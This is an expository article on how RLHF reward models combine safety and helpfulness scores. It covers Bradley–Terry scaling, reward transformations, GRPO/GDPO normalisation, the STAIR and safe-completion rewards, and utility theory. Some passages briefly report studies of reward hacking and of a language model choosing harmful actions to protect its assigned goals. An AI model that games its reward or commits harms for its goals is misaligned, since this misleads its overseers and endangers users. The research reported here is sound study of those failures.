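When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 99% if it is 4.6. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so fitting the model is logistic regression on reward differences.

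The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. A developer could therefore add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, and subtract 3 from every answer to another, without changing any predicted choice. A Bradley–Terry reward has a separate free shift for every prompt, whereas additive scores have only one per attribute. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

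Shifting every score by the same amount does no harm while a model only chooses among answers to one prompt. It matters when developers want zero to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. A training method called Safe RLHF sets this zero point by fitting a harm cost both to comparisons and to labels that mark each answer safe or unsafe, with positive costs meaning unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example in which the labels fail to keep a safe answer's cost below zero. One answer is very safe, with a cost of −0.9. Another is also labelled safe but is judged more harmful in every comparison with the first. With about five answers to a prompt, two comparisons raise the second answer's cost for each label that lowers it, so the best fit is a cost of about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

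The unit of a Bradley–Terry reward is less arbitrary than its zero, but it depends on how much judges disagree. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from a more general one in which the perceived quality gap between two answers varies randomly around an average. The reward gap equals that average divided by the scale of the noise, so if judges are twice as noisy, the reward gap between the same two answers is halved.

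The training procedure also affects the unit. If a reward model already orders every training comparison correctly, doubling all its rewards improves the fit, so the final scale depends on regularisation and on when training stops. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for graded judgments.

### A price that nobody chose

Suppose 95% of judges find answer A safer than answer B, and 70% find B more helpful. The safety model scores A 2.94 higher, the helpfulness model scores B 0.85 higher, and A has the higher total. Now suppose the safety judgments come from a hurried crowd, and only 65% notice that A is safer. The safety gap falls to 0.62, so B now has the higher total, even though the answers and the value people place on safety haven't changed.

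Careful judges would not fully solve the problem, because the share of people who prefer one answer to another does not measure how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Nearly everyone also prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice, so a Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same reward gap.

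Some developers set the exchange rate explicitly. The reward in *BSO* (2026) is the helpfulness reward minus a constant C for any answer labelled unsafe. With C = 5, an unsafe answer scores as well as a safe one only if helpfulness judges would prefer it by about 148 to 1. This makes the choice visible, but the unit of C still depends on the judges. If they become twice as noisy, the quality gap needed to offset the same C doubles.

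### Transforming rewards before adding them

Applying an increasing function to each reward keeps both separate rankings and changes the exchange rate between them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a function from a stated goal, that answers should be good in every respect. They count an answer as good if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer. Their reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards that the starting model's own answers earned on that prompt. The transformed reward is

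u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Subtracting the reference reward removes the free shift. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total is the log-probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless, provided judges assess the two properties of a given answer independently.

In one example, a balanced answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, while an uneven answer beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Each answer's raw rewards add up to about 4.4. After the transformation, the balanced answer has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, against 45% for the uneven one, and training favours the balanced answer by about 1.8 to 1.

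The exchange rate now varies with the answer, because a small gain in either raw reward is weighted by the answer's chance of failing on that property. The uneven answer has a 0.55 chance of failing on its weak property and a 0.01 chance on its strong one, so a small gain in the weak property's reward counts 55 times as much as an equal gain in the strong one's.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Summing the transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than summing the raw rewards did, at every strength of the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Noisier judges still change the exchange rate, however, because they pull every probability towards 50%.

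Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) drew on the Inada conditions from economics in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, a workshop paper first posted in 2025. These conditions describe goods, such as bread, that are very valuable to someone who has almost none and add less value as the supply grows. The researchers left the helpfulness reward unchanged, but doubled the harmlessness reward below a threshold and replaced it with log(1 + excess) above the threshold. A small gain in harmlessness is therefore worth twice as much as an equal gain in helpfulness below the threshold, half as much when the answer is already one unit above it, and a quarter as much at three units above.

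They trained Gemma 2B with this reward and with the plain sum, and had a larger Gemma model compare the answers. Excluding ties, the model trained on the transformed reward won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Without the doubling, helpfulness dropped severely because the model avoided more questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalising harm less makes a model more helpful.

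The researchers chose the doubling and the threshold by searching for the best average of the two win rates. The exchange rate therefore depends on weighting the win rates equally, which needs its own justification. The researchers also set the threshold at 0 for every prompt, even though the zero of a Bradley–Terry reward can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Normalising each reward separately

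Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Developers with several rewards usually add them first. Subtracting the average then removes any constant added to every answer's reward for that prompt, and dividing the sum by one number scales every reward equally, so the exchange rate stays the same. The reward that varies most therefore dominates, a bias that *MO-GRPO* (2025) says can lead to reward hacking.

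Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found in *GDPO* that adding rewards before normalising them also discards information. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer passes one or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then normalises across the whole batch. Before that last step, an answer that passes both has an advantage of 1.41 rather than 0.71.

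GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the tests, though none of the rewards measured safety. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to call software tools reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, against 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% correct formatting, against 76.3%. A small DeepSeek model trained with a length limit solved 29.4% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition with GDPO, against 23.1% with GRPO, and broke the limit less often.

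Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the exchange rate between them by an amount that depends on how much the rewards vary across the current answers. Suppose 16 answers receive a pass-or-fail safety reward. If eight are unsafe, a safe answer scores about 1.9 higher than an unsafe one after the division. If only one is unsafe, the difference is 4.0, so the penalty for a violation roughly doubles as violations become rare. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which compares training methods for dementia-care agents, treats this as an advantage because a rare but consistent safety signal still influences training. Designers may well agree, but the doubling comes from the normalisation, not from a judgment about harm.

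Explicit weights do not reliably restore control over the exchange rate. Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, and the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to do it even at the lower weights. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's AIME accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Brevity then counts only when the answer is right, so the total reward is no longer the sum of separate length and correctness scores.

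### Asking how much better

None of these methods involves asking people how much they value safety. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from labels that record only which answer is better. In their example, one model makes an improvement worth 100 on one prompt by removing a critical medical error, and another makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although its improvements total only 0.4.

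They therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took the labellers roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The reward model then learns to score answers so that the gap between the two scores matches the amount. On pairs held out of training, its squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than that of a model trained on choices. Training on amounts should help a model predict them, so this result is stronger evidence that the amounts can be learned than that they are the right prices.

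Money gives safety and style a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which scales all their judgments equally and so preserves their exchange rate between the two. The payments were hypothetical, though, and someone might offer little to prevent a harm that would fall on other people.

Grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" are easier to collect. Developers used to assign them numbers by hand, and the Llama 2 team tried reward margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the cut-offs between grades from the data, together with the rewards. Their version made 35% fewer ranking errors on a standard benchmark than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (282 against 433). They also report that the average size of an error fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. Unlike the number of errors, their size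 depends on the scale of the rewards, and regularising the cut-offs tends to shrink that scale, which may explain some of the 87% drop.

Response times are even easier to collect, and people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as one annotator's judgments, because some people are quicker than others. In simulations, this method matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. But people may also choose faster when a difference is obvious, and a spelling mistake can be more obvious than a dangerous dose.

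If judges compare safety and helpfulness separately, their grades and response times do not put the two on one scale, because "significantly safer" may not be worth the same as "significantly more helpful". To find the exchange rate, someone has to choose between a safer answer and a more helpful one.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, joined two scales in this way, using a language model's preferences instead of its designers'. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare 14 goals with one another and 18 harms with one another, and fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to each set. The two scales shared neither a unit nor a zero, so they could not predict which harms the model would commit for which goals. The researchers then presented all 252 conflicts between a goal and a harm, and fitted

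log-odds of choosing the harm = a + b × goal importance − c × harm severity

The ratio of b to c is the model's exchange rate. This formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. Letting a goal's effect depend on the harm and adjusting for the type of harm raised the figure only to 59%. Giving every goal and harm its own effect, without interactions, raised it to 81%, so more of the error came from the separate scales than from adding them together.

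The constant a was less stable. Setting 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios shifted the log-odds by about 7.5 towards refusal, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.10. Such a line leaves the ratio of b to c unchanged, although individual conflicts scattered widely around it.

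## What if the value of performance depends on how safe the outcome is?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed. A safe answer explains which products to keep apart and what to do after breathing the fumes. More detail improves that answer but worsens an unsafe one that explains how to produce the gas. The designers might rank four possible answers from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

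| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 4 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 1 |

Like the preferences of Fishburn's diner, this ranking violates single cancellation, because more detail makes safe answers better and unsafe answers worse. No sum of separate scores for safety and detail can reproduce the ranking, but numbering the four kinds of answer from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) would still work as a scalar reward.

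### Sign dependence

Multiplication can produce a flip like this one. Multiplying a list of numbers by a positive number keeps their order, multiplying by a negative number reverses it, and multiplying by zero makes them all equal. Performance is sign dependent on safety if every safety level either keeps the ranking of performance levels, reverses it, or ties all the levels. The condition comes from polynomial conjoint measurement, a theory of rules that combine scores by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Krantz and Tversky explained the theory to psychologists in a 1971 paper.

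A reward of the form

F(S) × H + G(S)

where S is safety and H is performance, can fit only preferences that are sign dependent in this way. If F is the same positive number at every safety level, the formula is an ordinary sum.

Sign dependence can fail only if there are at least three levels of detail. Suppose a chatbot can answer virology questions with one sentence, a general overview or a full laboratory protocol. For a plainly innocent question, the designers prefer the protocol, then the overview, then the sentence. If they can't tell whether the person asking is a student or an attacker, they might prefer the overview, then the sentence, then the protocol. The second ranking neither matches the first nor reverses it, so no multiplier based on the riskiness of the question can produce both.

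### The STAIR reward

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, designed a reward that changes sign for training language models to reason about risks before they answer. Helpfulness H and safety S both run from −1 to 1, and S is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. The researchers set three requirements:

1. Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
2. More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one.
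3. At some fixed safety level C₁, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness. At some fixed helpfulness level C, they equal differences in safety.

The third requirement means that when all the answers have safety C₁, the search for good reasoning works just as it would if helpfulness were the only reward.

They also assumed that the effect of a small gain in helpfulness depends only on safety, and called that effect F(S). The reward must then be F(S)·H + G(S) for some function G. At safety C₁, differences in reward can equal differences in helpfulness only if F(C₁) = 1. At helpfulness C, the reward is C·F(S) + G(S), which must equal S plus a constant c. Solving for G gives

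R = F(S)·H + S − C·F(S) + c

By the second requirement, F is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones, and since F is continuous, F(0) = 0.

The assumption about F rules out diminishing returns, because at a given safety level each extra unit of helpfulness has to count the same. The derivation also leaves out the first requirement, which depends on the choice of constants. With F(S) = S and c = 0, the formula becomes S × (H + 1 − C). If C is 1, the reward is S × H, and a safe answer with the lowest helpfulness scores −1 while an equally unhelpful unsafe one can score 1. Any negative C keeps the bracket positive, so that safe answers score above zero and unsafe ones below it. Zhang and colleagues chose C = −1, which gives

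R = S × H + 2S = S × (H + 2)

The result is a single number between −3 and 3, so it is a scalar reward. For the four answers about cleaners, S is 1 if the answer is safe and −1 if it is unsafe, and H is 0 if it is brief and 1 if it is detailed. The safe answers get rewards of 2 (brief) and 3 (detailed), and the unsafe answers get −2 (brief) and −3 (detailed). This matches the designers' ranking.

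In the experiments, each model rated its own answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness but labelled them only as safe or unsafe. When S can only be 1 or −1, the plain sum H + 2S gives every safe answer the same reward as the STAIR formula, and it also ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. The two rules differ only on unsafe answers. The most helpful unsafe answer scores −1 under the sum and −3 under STAIR.

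### What the STAIR experiments found

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, on nearly 20,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o. In three further rounds, each model explored a tree of possible reasoning steps for each prompt, and the STAIR reward of the final answers determined the value of the steps leading to them. They paired better steps with worse ones and trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred step more likely relative to the rejected one.

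The table gives results for Llama. The first column shows resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), scored from 0 to 1. The second is the win rate against GPT-4 on everyday instructions, and the third is accuracy on school mathematics problems. SACPO is an earlier method that trains for helpfulness and safety in two steps.

| | Jailbreak resistance | Wins against GPT-4 | Mathematics |
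|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO | 0.73 | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| STAIR, first stage only | 0.65 | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR, all three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% | 87.6% |

Qwen's jailbreak resistance rose from 0.38 to 0.85 and its win rate from 20.1% to 26.3%. But both models scored lower on a test of privacy awareness after the third round than after the first.

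About half of Llama's gain in jailbreak resistance came from the first stage, which did not use the reward. Zhang and colleagues tested training on single steps and repeating the rounds, but they did not compare their reward with a sum. The sign change may have made little difference, because they kept a pair only if the better step's value passed a threshold. A high enough threshold would exclude most pairs in which both steps led to unsafe answers.

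The sign change can still matter when a step leads to a mix of safe and unsafe answers, because the step's value is the average of their rewards. Averaging also weakens the priority for safety. Suppose 60% of the answers that follow a step are safe and as helpful as possible, with a reward of 3, and the other 40% are unsafe and unhelpful, with a reward of −1. The step's value is 1.4, which is higher than the value of 1 for a step that always leads to a safe but unhelpful answer.

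### Moving the interaction into the safety score

The flip in the cleaner example depends partly on putting all unsafe answers in one category. If the designers graded answers by how much harm they could do, a detailed recipe would get a lower safety score than a vague one. Suppose both safe answers score 0 for safety, the brief unsafe answer −5 and the detailed one −10, with usefulness scores of 1 for brief and 2 for detailed. The totals are 1 and 2 for the safe answers and −4 and −8 for the unsafe ones, so adding the two scores now reproduces the ranking.

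Single cancellation no longer rules out a sum of safety and performance, because the brief and detailed unsafe answers are at different safety levels. To test single cancellation, the designers would have to compare two equally harmful answers, one more useful than the other, and they might well prefer the more useful one. Grading safety this way is harder, because the grader has to judge how much harm each detail adds.

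OpenAI made a similar change when it trained GPT-5. It had trained earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. Under the new method, called safe-completions, graders score the answer itself. The reward is

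r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that fully follows the safety policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between.

This rule can produce the ranking for the ambiguous virology question. Suppose the sentence, the overview and the protocol have helpfulness scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and safety scores of 1, 1 and 0. Their rewards are then 0.3, 0.6 and 0, so the overview comes first and the protocol last.

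### When a product is a sum in disguise

Any product of positive scores, like the multiplied clearance and arrival scores earlier, ranks outcomes the same way as the sum of the scores' logarithms, so it passes every cancellation test. In physics, for example, an object's mass is its density times its volume. Luce and Narens point out that mass can therefore be measured through these two factors as well as on a balance.

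Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, notes that this equivalence holds only if all the values are positive. At s = 0, every answer gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A vague recipe for a weapon gets the same reward as a detailed one, although among safe answers a more detailed answer would get a higher reward. Single cancellation therefore fails, and the conversion to a sum also fails because zero has no logarithm.

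Replacing 0 with 0.01 would make the ranking additive again, but it would also let helpfulness make up for severe violations. A severely unsafe answer with full helpfulness would tie with a safe answer whose helpfulness was 0.01.

Safety also has no effect on the reward when h = 0, so a completely useless refusal gets the same reward as a severe violation. Yuan and colleagues avoid this for good refusals by giving credit for indirect help, such as explaining the refusal or suggesting safe alternatives, so these refusals can earn a positive reward.

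When the safety score s is between 0 and 1, multiplying it by the helpfulness score h lets greater helpfulness make up for a minor violation. A borderline violation with s = 0.5 and h = 0.9 earns 0.45, more than the 0.4 earned by a fully safe answer with h = 0.4. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as the most helpful answer within strict safety limits, but the product does not strictly limit minor violations. The lower the grader scores these violations for safety, the less often they earn more than safe answers.

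Multiplying also requires a meaningful zero. Suppose one answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0.4 and another has h = 0.5 and s = 0.8. The second has the higher product, 0.40 to 0.36. Adding 1 to both safety scores puts the first ahead, 1.26 to 0.90, but wouldn't change the ranking if h and s were summed. Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero, so developers can't simply multiply them. The safe-completion graders have fixed endpoints, with 0 for a severe violation and 1 for full compliance.

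A product of positive scores can't fall below zero, which limits how heavily it can penalise anything. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* gives a related result for utilities that also represent choices between gambles. The paper derives additive, multiplicative and "quasi-additive" forms, and finds that if the utility has no upper or lower limit, either preferences over some attribute reverse or the form must be additive. The multiplicative form for two attributes can be written

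1 + ku = (1 + ks)(1 + kp)

where u is the utility, s and p are the separate scores, and k is a constant other than zero. If preferences never reverse, both brackets stay positive, and so does 1 + ku. Then u can't go below −1/k when k is positive, or above −1/k when k is negative. Designers whose preferences take one of the paper's forms, and who want unlimited penalties and bonuses without reversals, therefore have to use a sum.

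### How safe-completions performed

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completions by testing two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use. The models in the first pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, data and general ability.

In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

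Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

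The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably minor.

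The controlled comparison is good evidence for safe-completions as a whole, but it doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them. The new training also included examples of partial answers and helpful refusals, and it rewarded indirect help. Adding the same two scores might have produced much of the improvement.

### Gates and switches

A gate gives a safe answer its helpfulness score and an unsafe answer zero. It is the product rule with s limited to 0 and 1, so it has the same problem at zero. Giving a length reward only for correct answers, as in the GDPO experiments, is also a gate. The *BSO* reward looks similar but is a sum. It subtracts a constant from the helpfulness of unsafe answers, so among unsafe answers, more helpful ones still score higher.

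The reward can switch between a safety score and a helpfulness score. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is an early example. Its reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as safety-related or the answer's safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

On prompts marked as safety-related, this reward is a sum in which helpfulness has no weight. On other prompts, changing the helpfulness score can reverse the ranking of safety levels. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and two answers have safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16. The less safe answer earns 0.14 however helpful it is, while the safer one earns its helpfulness score. The less safe answer therefore earns more if both have a helpfulness score of 0.05, but less if both have a score of 0.9. Single cancellation fails, this time because the ranking of safety levels depends on helpfulness.

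The switch still produces one scalar reward, but designers are unlikely to want that reversal. Subtracting 1 from every score below the threshold would remove it, because those scores would all fall below zero. The ranking still wouldn't fit a sum, because helpfulness would count only above the threshold.

### Tests with three attributes

If helpfulness is split into accuracy and clarity, engineers might multiply safety, accuracy and clarity together, or they might use safety × (accuracy + clarity). Psychologists once faced the same choice. Clark Hull modelled performance as learning × drive × incentive, and Kenneth Spence as learning × (drive + incentive). Tversky points out that the two models make the same predictions whenever any one factor stays fixed, so an experiment has to vary all three to tell them apart.

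For example, suppose one answer scores 1 for safety and 5 for accuracy, and another scores 2 and 1. If both score 1 for clarity, the first answer gets the higher reward under either rule, by 5 to 2 with the product and 6 to 4 with the bracketed sum. If both score 10 for clarity, the first still gets the higher reward with the product, by 50 to 20, but the second gets it with the bracketed sum, by 22 to 15.

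The general test is whether the ranking of combinations of two attributes depends on the third. With positive scores, a sum or a product of all three passes for every pair. For safety × (accuracy + clarity), only the ranking of accuracy and clarity together is always independent of the third attribute. But the same is true of safety + accuracy × clarity, so telling these two rules apart takes another test, called distributive cancellation. Write a, b, c and d for accuracy scores, w, x, y and z for clarity scores, and u and v for safety scores. If safety multiplies the sum of the other two, three comparisons might give

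(a + w)u ≥ (c + y)v

(b + x)u ≥ (d + z)v

(d + y)v ≥ (b + w)u

Adding them and cancelling leaves

(a + x)u ≥ (c + z)v

The designers must therefore judge the answer with accuracy a, clarity x and safety u to be at least as good as the one with accuracy c, clarity z and safety v. If answers are scored by safety + accuracy × clarity, the first three comparisons can hold while this last comparison fails.

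Tversky also proved a condition that covers every polynomial rule, even when people have compared only some of the outcomes. Roughly, it must be possible to extend their comparisons by the usual rules for adding and multiplying inequalities without making any quantity greater than itself. Scott's condition plays the same role for sums.

Checking a polynomial rule is harder in practice, because linear programming can't handle unknown scores that are multiplied together. Logarithms solve this problem for a product such as the STAIR reward if the designers already know which answers count as safe. Each comparison between two safe answers becomes an inequality between sums of logarithms. For two unsafe answers, the inequality uses the logarithm of the absolute value of S, and the better answer has the smaller total. For a safe and an unsafe answer, the designers only need to check that the safe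 one always ranks higher.

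## Does a sum that ranks outcomes also rank risks and sequences?

The cancellation tests all compare outcomes that are certain. But a trained policy's outcomes depend partly on chance, and reinforcement learning compares policies by their expected total reward, so the scores also have to rank gambles.

In the delivery example, the designers' trade-offs gave a total of 6 to the best run (1.5 metres of clearance and 21 minutes) and 0 to the worst (0.5 metres and 30 minutes). A wide, slow run (1.5 metres and 30 minutes) and a narrow, fast one (0.5 metres and 21 minutes) each totalled 3. Suppose one policy produces the best run half the time and the worst run the other half, while another always produces the wide, slow run. Both have an expected total of 3, but the designers may well prefer the second policy. They could do so without contradicting any of their answers, because nobody asked them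 to compare risks.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences between gambles amount to maximising an expected value. The modern version of their result has four axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, require the designers' ranking of gambles to be a weak order. The other two apply to any gambles A, B and C.

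- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as a chance p of B, and otherwise C. This holds for every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some chance of A, and otherwise C, is exactly as good as B.

The argument for independence is that if C happens, the choice between A and B made no difference, so C should not affect that choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated this axiom explicitly, which caused confusion until Edmond Malinvaud resolved it in 1952 (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995, *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*). Strict priority for safety violates a different axiom, continuity.

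If the designers' preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome has a utility u such that they prefer whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The converse is also true. The designers can give the best run a utility of 1, the worst run 0, and every other run its break-even chance. If they find the wide, slow run exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best run and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. The narrow, fast run ties with it, so its utility is also 0.7.

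These designers therefore assign a utility of 0 to a total of 0, 0.7 to a total of 3, and 1 to a total of 6. Their utility is a function of the total, and the expected total ranks gambles correctly only if that function is linear.

Utilities form an interval scale, so the designers can no longer take logarithms to turn a product into a sum.

### Additive independence

Preferences satisfy additive independence when they depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on how the attributes occur together. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) defined independence through indifference between certain pairs of gambles and proved that it makes the utility a sum.

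The standard test uses two such gambles. Suppose an agent can finish a task or fail, and can cause an accident or stay safe.

- Gamble 1 is an even chance of (safe, done) or (accident, failed).
- Gamble 2 is an even chance of (safe, failed) or (accident, done).

Each gamble has a 50% chance of an accident and a 50% chance of a finished task. With a safety score s and a performance score p, both have the same expected total:

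½[s(safe) + s(accident)] + ½[p(done) + p(failed)]

Every additive reward therefore gives both gambles the same expected value, whatever the weights, but a person may prefer one to the other. If a surgical robot kills the patient, it hardly matters that it completed the operation, so a hospital might prefer gamble 1, in which a completed task never coincides with an accident. A small company that might survive either an accident or a missed deadline, but not both, would prefer gamble 2. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives an example like the hospital's, with a utility that favours health and wealth occurring together.

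The following utilities fit the two cases.

| | Hospital | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, done | 1 | 1 |
| Safe, failed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accident, done | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Accident, failed | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of gamble 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of gamble 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The hospital and the company rank the four outcomes in the same order. Giving 2 points for safety and 1 for finishing reproduces that order, so both rankings pass every cancellation test. But no sum of safety and finishing points reproduces the choice either one makes between the gambles. A scalar reward can reproduce either choice by giving each of the four outcomes its own number.

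Passing the test for all pairs of levels is also sufficient for a sum, as long as every combination of levels is possible. Suppose the designers are always indifferent between an even chance of (a, x) or (b, y) and an even chance of (a, y) or (b, x). Then

u(a, x) + u(b, y) = u(a, y) + u(b, x)

Hold b and y fixed as a reference run and rearrange:

u(a, x) = u(a, y) + [u(b, x) − u(b, y)]

The first term depends only on a and the bracket depends only on x, so the first term can serve as the safety score and the bracket as the performance score.

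If some combinations are impossible, 50-50 gambles may not be enough. Suppose narrow runs are always on time or early, medium runs late or on time, and wide runs late or early. Any two clearances share only one arrival time, so the designers can't construct even one pair of 50-50 gambles for the test. They need gambles with three outcomes, such as equal chances of (narrow, early), (medium, on time) and (wide, late) against equal chances of (narrow, on time), (medium, late) and (wide, early).

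### Keeney's form

A weaker condition, utility independence, applies to gambles on one attribute while the other stays fixed. Performance is utility independent of safety if the designers' choices between gambles on arrival time are the same at every clearance. When safety is also utility independent of performance, the utility takes a form that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

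Here u₁ is the utility of safety alone and u₂ that of performance alone, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of the best safety with the worst performance, and k₂ is the reverse. The best outcome on both attributes has utility 1, which fixes k:

k₁ + k₂ + k·k₁k₂ = 1

When performance is fixed, u is a constant plus a multiple of u₁, as the lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* point out. If the multiple is positive, the performance level doesn't affect choices between safety gambles, so the form fits the condition.

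The form reduces to a sum when k = 0, which means k₁ + k₂ = 1. For the hospital, k₁ is 0.8 and k₂ is 0.1, so k is 1.25 and the product term adds 0.1 when both attributes are at their best. For the company, k₁ is 0.8 and k₂ is 0.5, so k is −0.75 and the product term subtracts 0.3. The two-gamble test shows the sign of k, because gamble 1 has an expected utility of ½ and gamble 2 has ½(k₁ + k₂).

Keeney's form is the earlier multiplicative rule 1 + ku = (1 + ks)(1 + kp), with s = k₁u₁ and p = k₂u₂. When both brackets are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that correctly ranks outcomes known with certainty. Therefore, when k is not zero, designers' preferences can pass every ordinal test for adding and a summed reward can still produce the wrong policy. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* describes the whole family of utilities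 that pass these tests. Roughly, each one transforms the separate scores, combines them and transforms the result back.

If only performance is utility independent of safety, the form is looser:

u = g(safety) + h(safety) × u₂

This has the same form as F(S)·H + G(S), the general reward behind STAIR, but here the multiplier F(S) is always positive. STAIR's multiplier is negative for unsafe answers, so it reverses the ranking of both helpfulness levels and gambles over helpfulness.

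Checking these conditions takes few questions. In *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, Keeney shows that for n attributes, n assumptions are enough to ensure that the utility function is either multiplicative or additive. Each assumption involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over a single attribute. The paper sketches an application to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport.

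### Averaging before or after combining

When engineers compare models, they often average the safety scores and the performance scores separately before combining them. Expected utility combines the attributes of each outcome first, then averages over outcomes. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, note that economists have no consensus on which order is right, and develop a theory that includes both.

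If the engineer averages first, gambles 1 and 2 always get the same score, because they have the same accident rate and the same completion rate. This is true even if the engineer combines the two rates with a curved formula instead of a sum. If the engineer combines first, the scores can differ, as they did for the hospital and the company.

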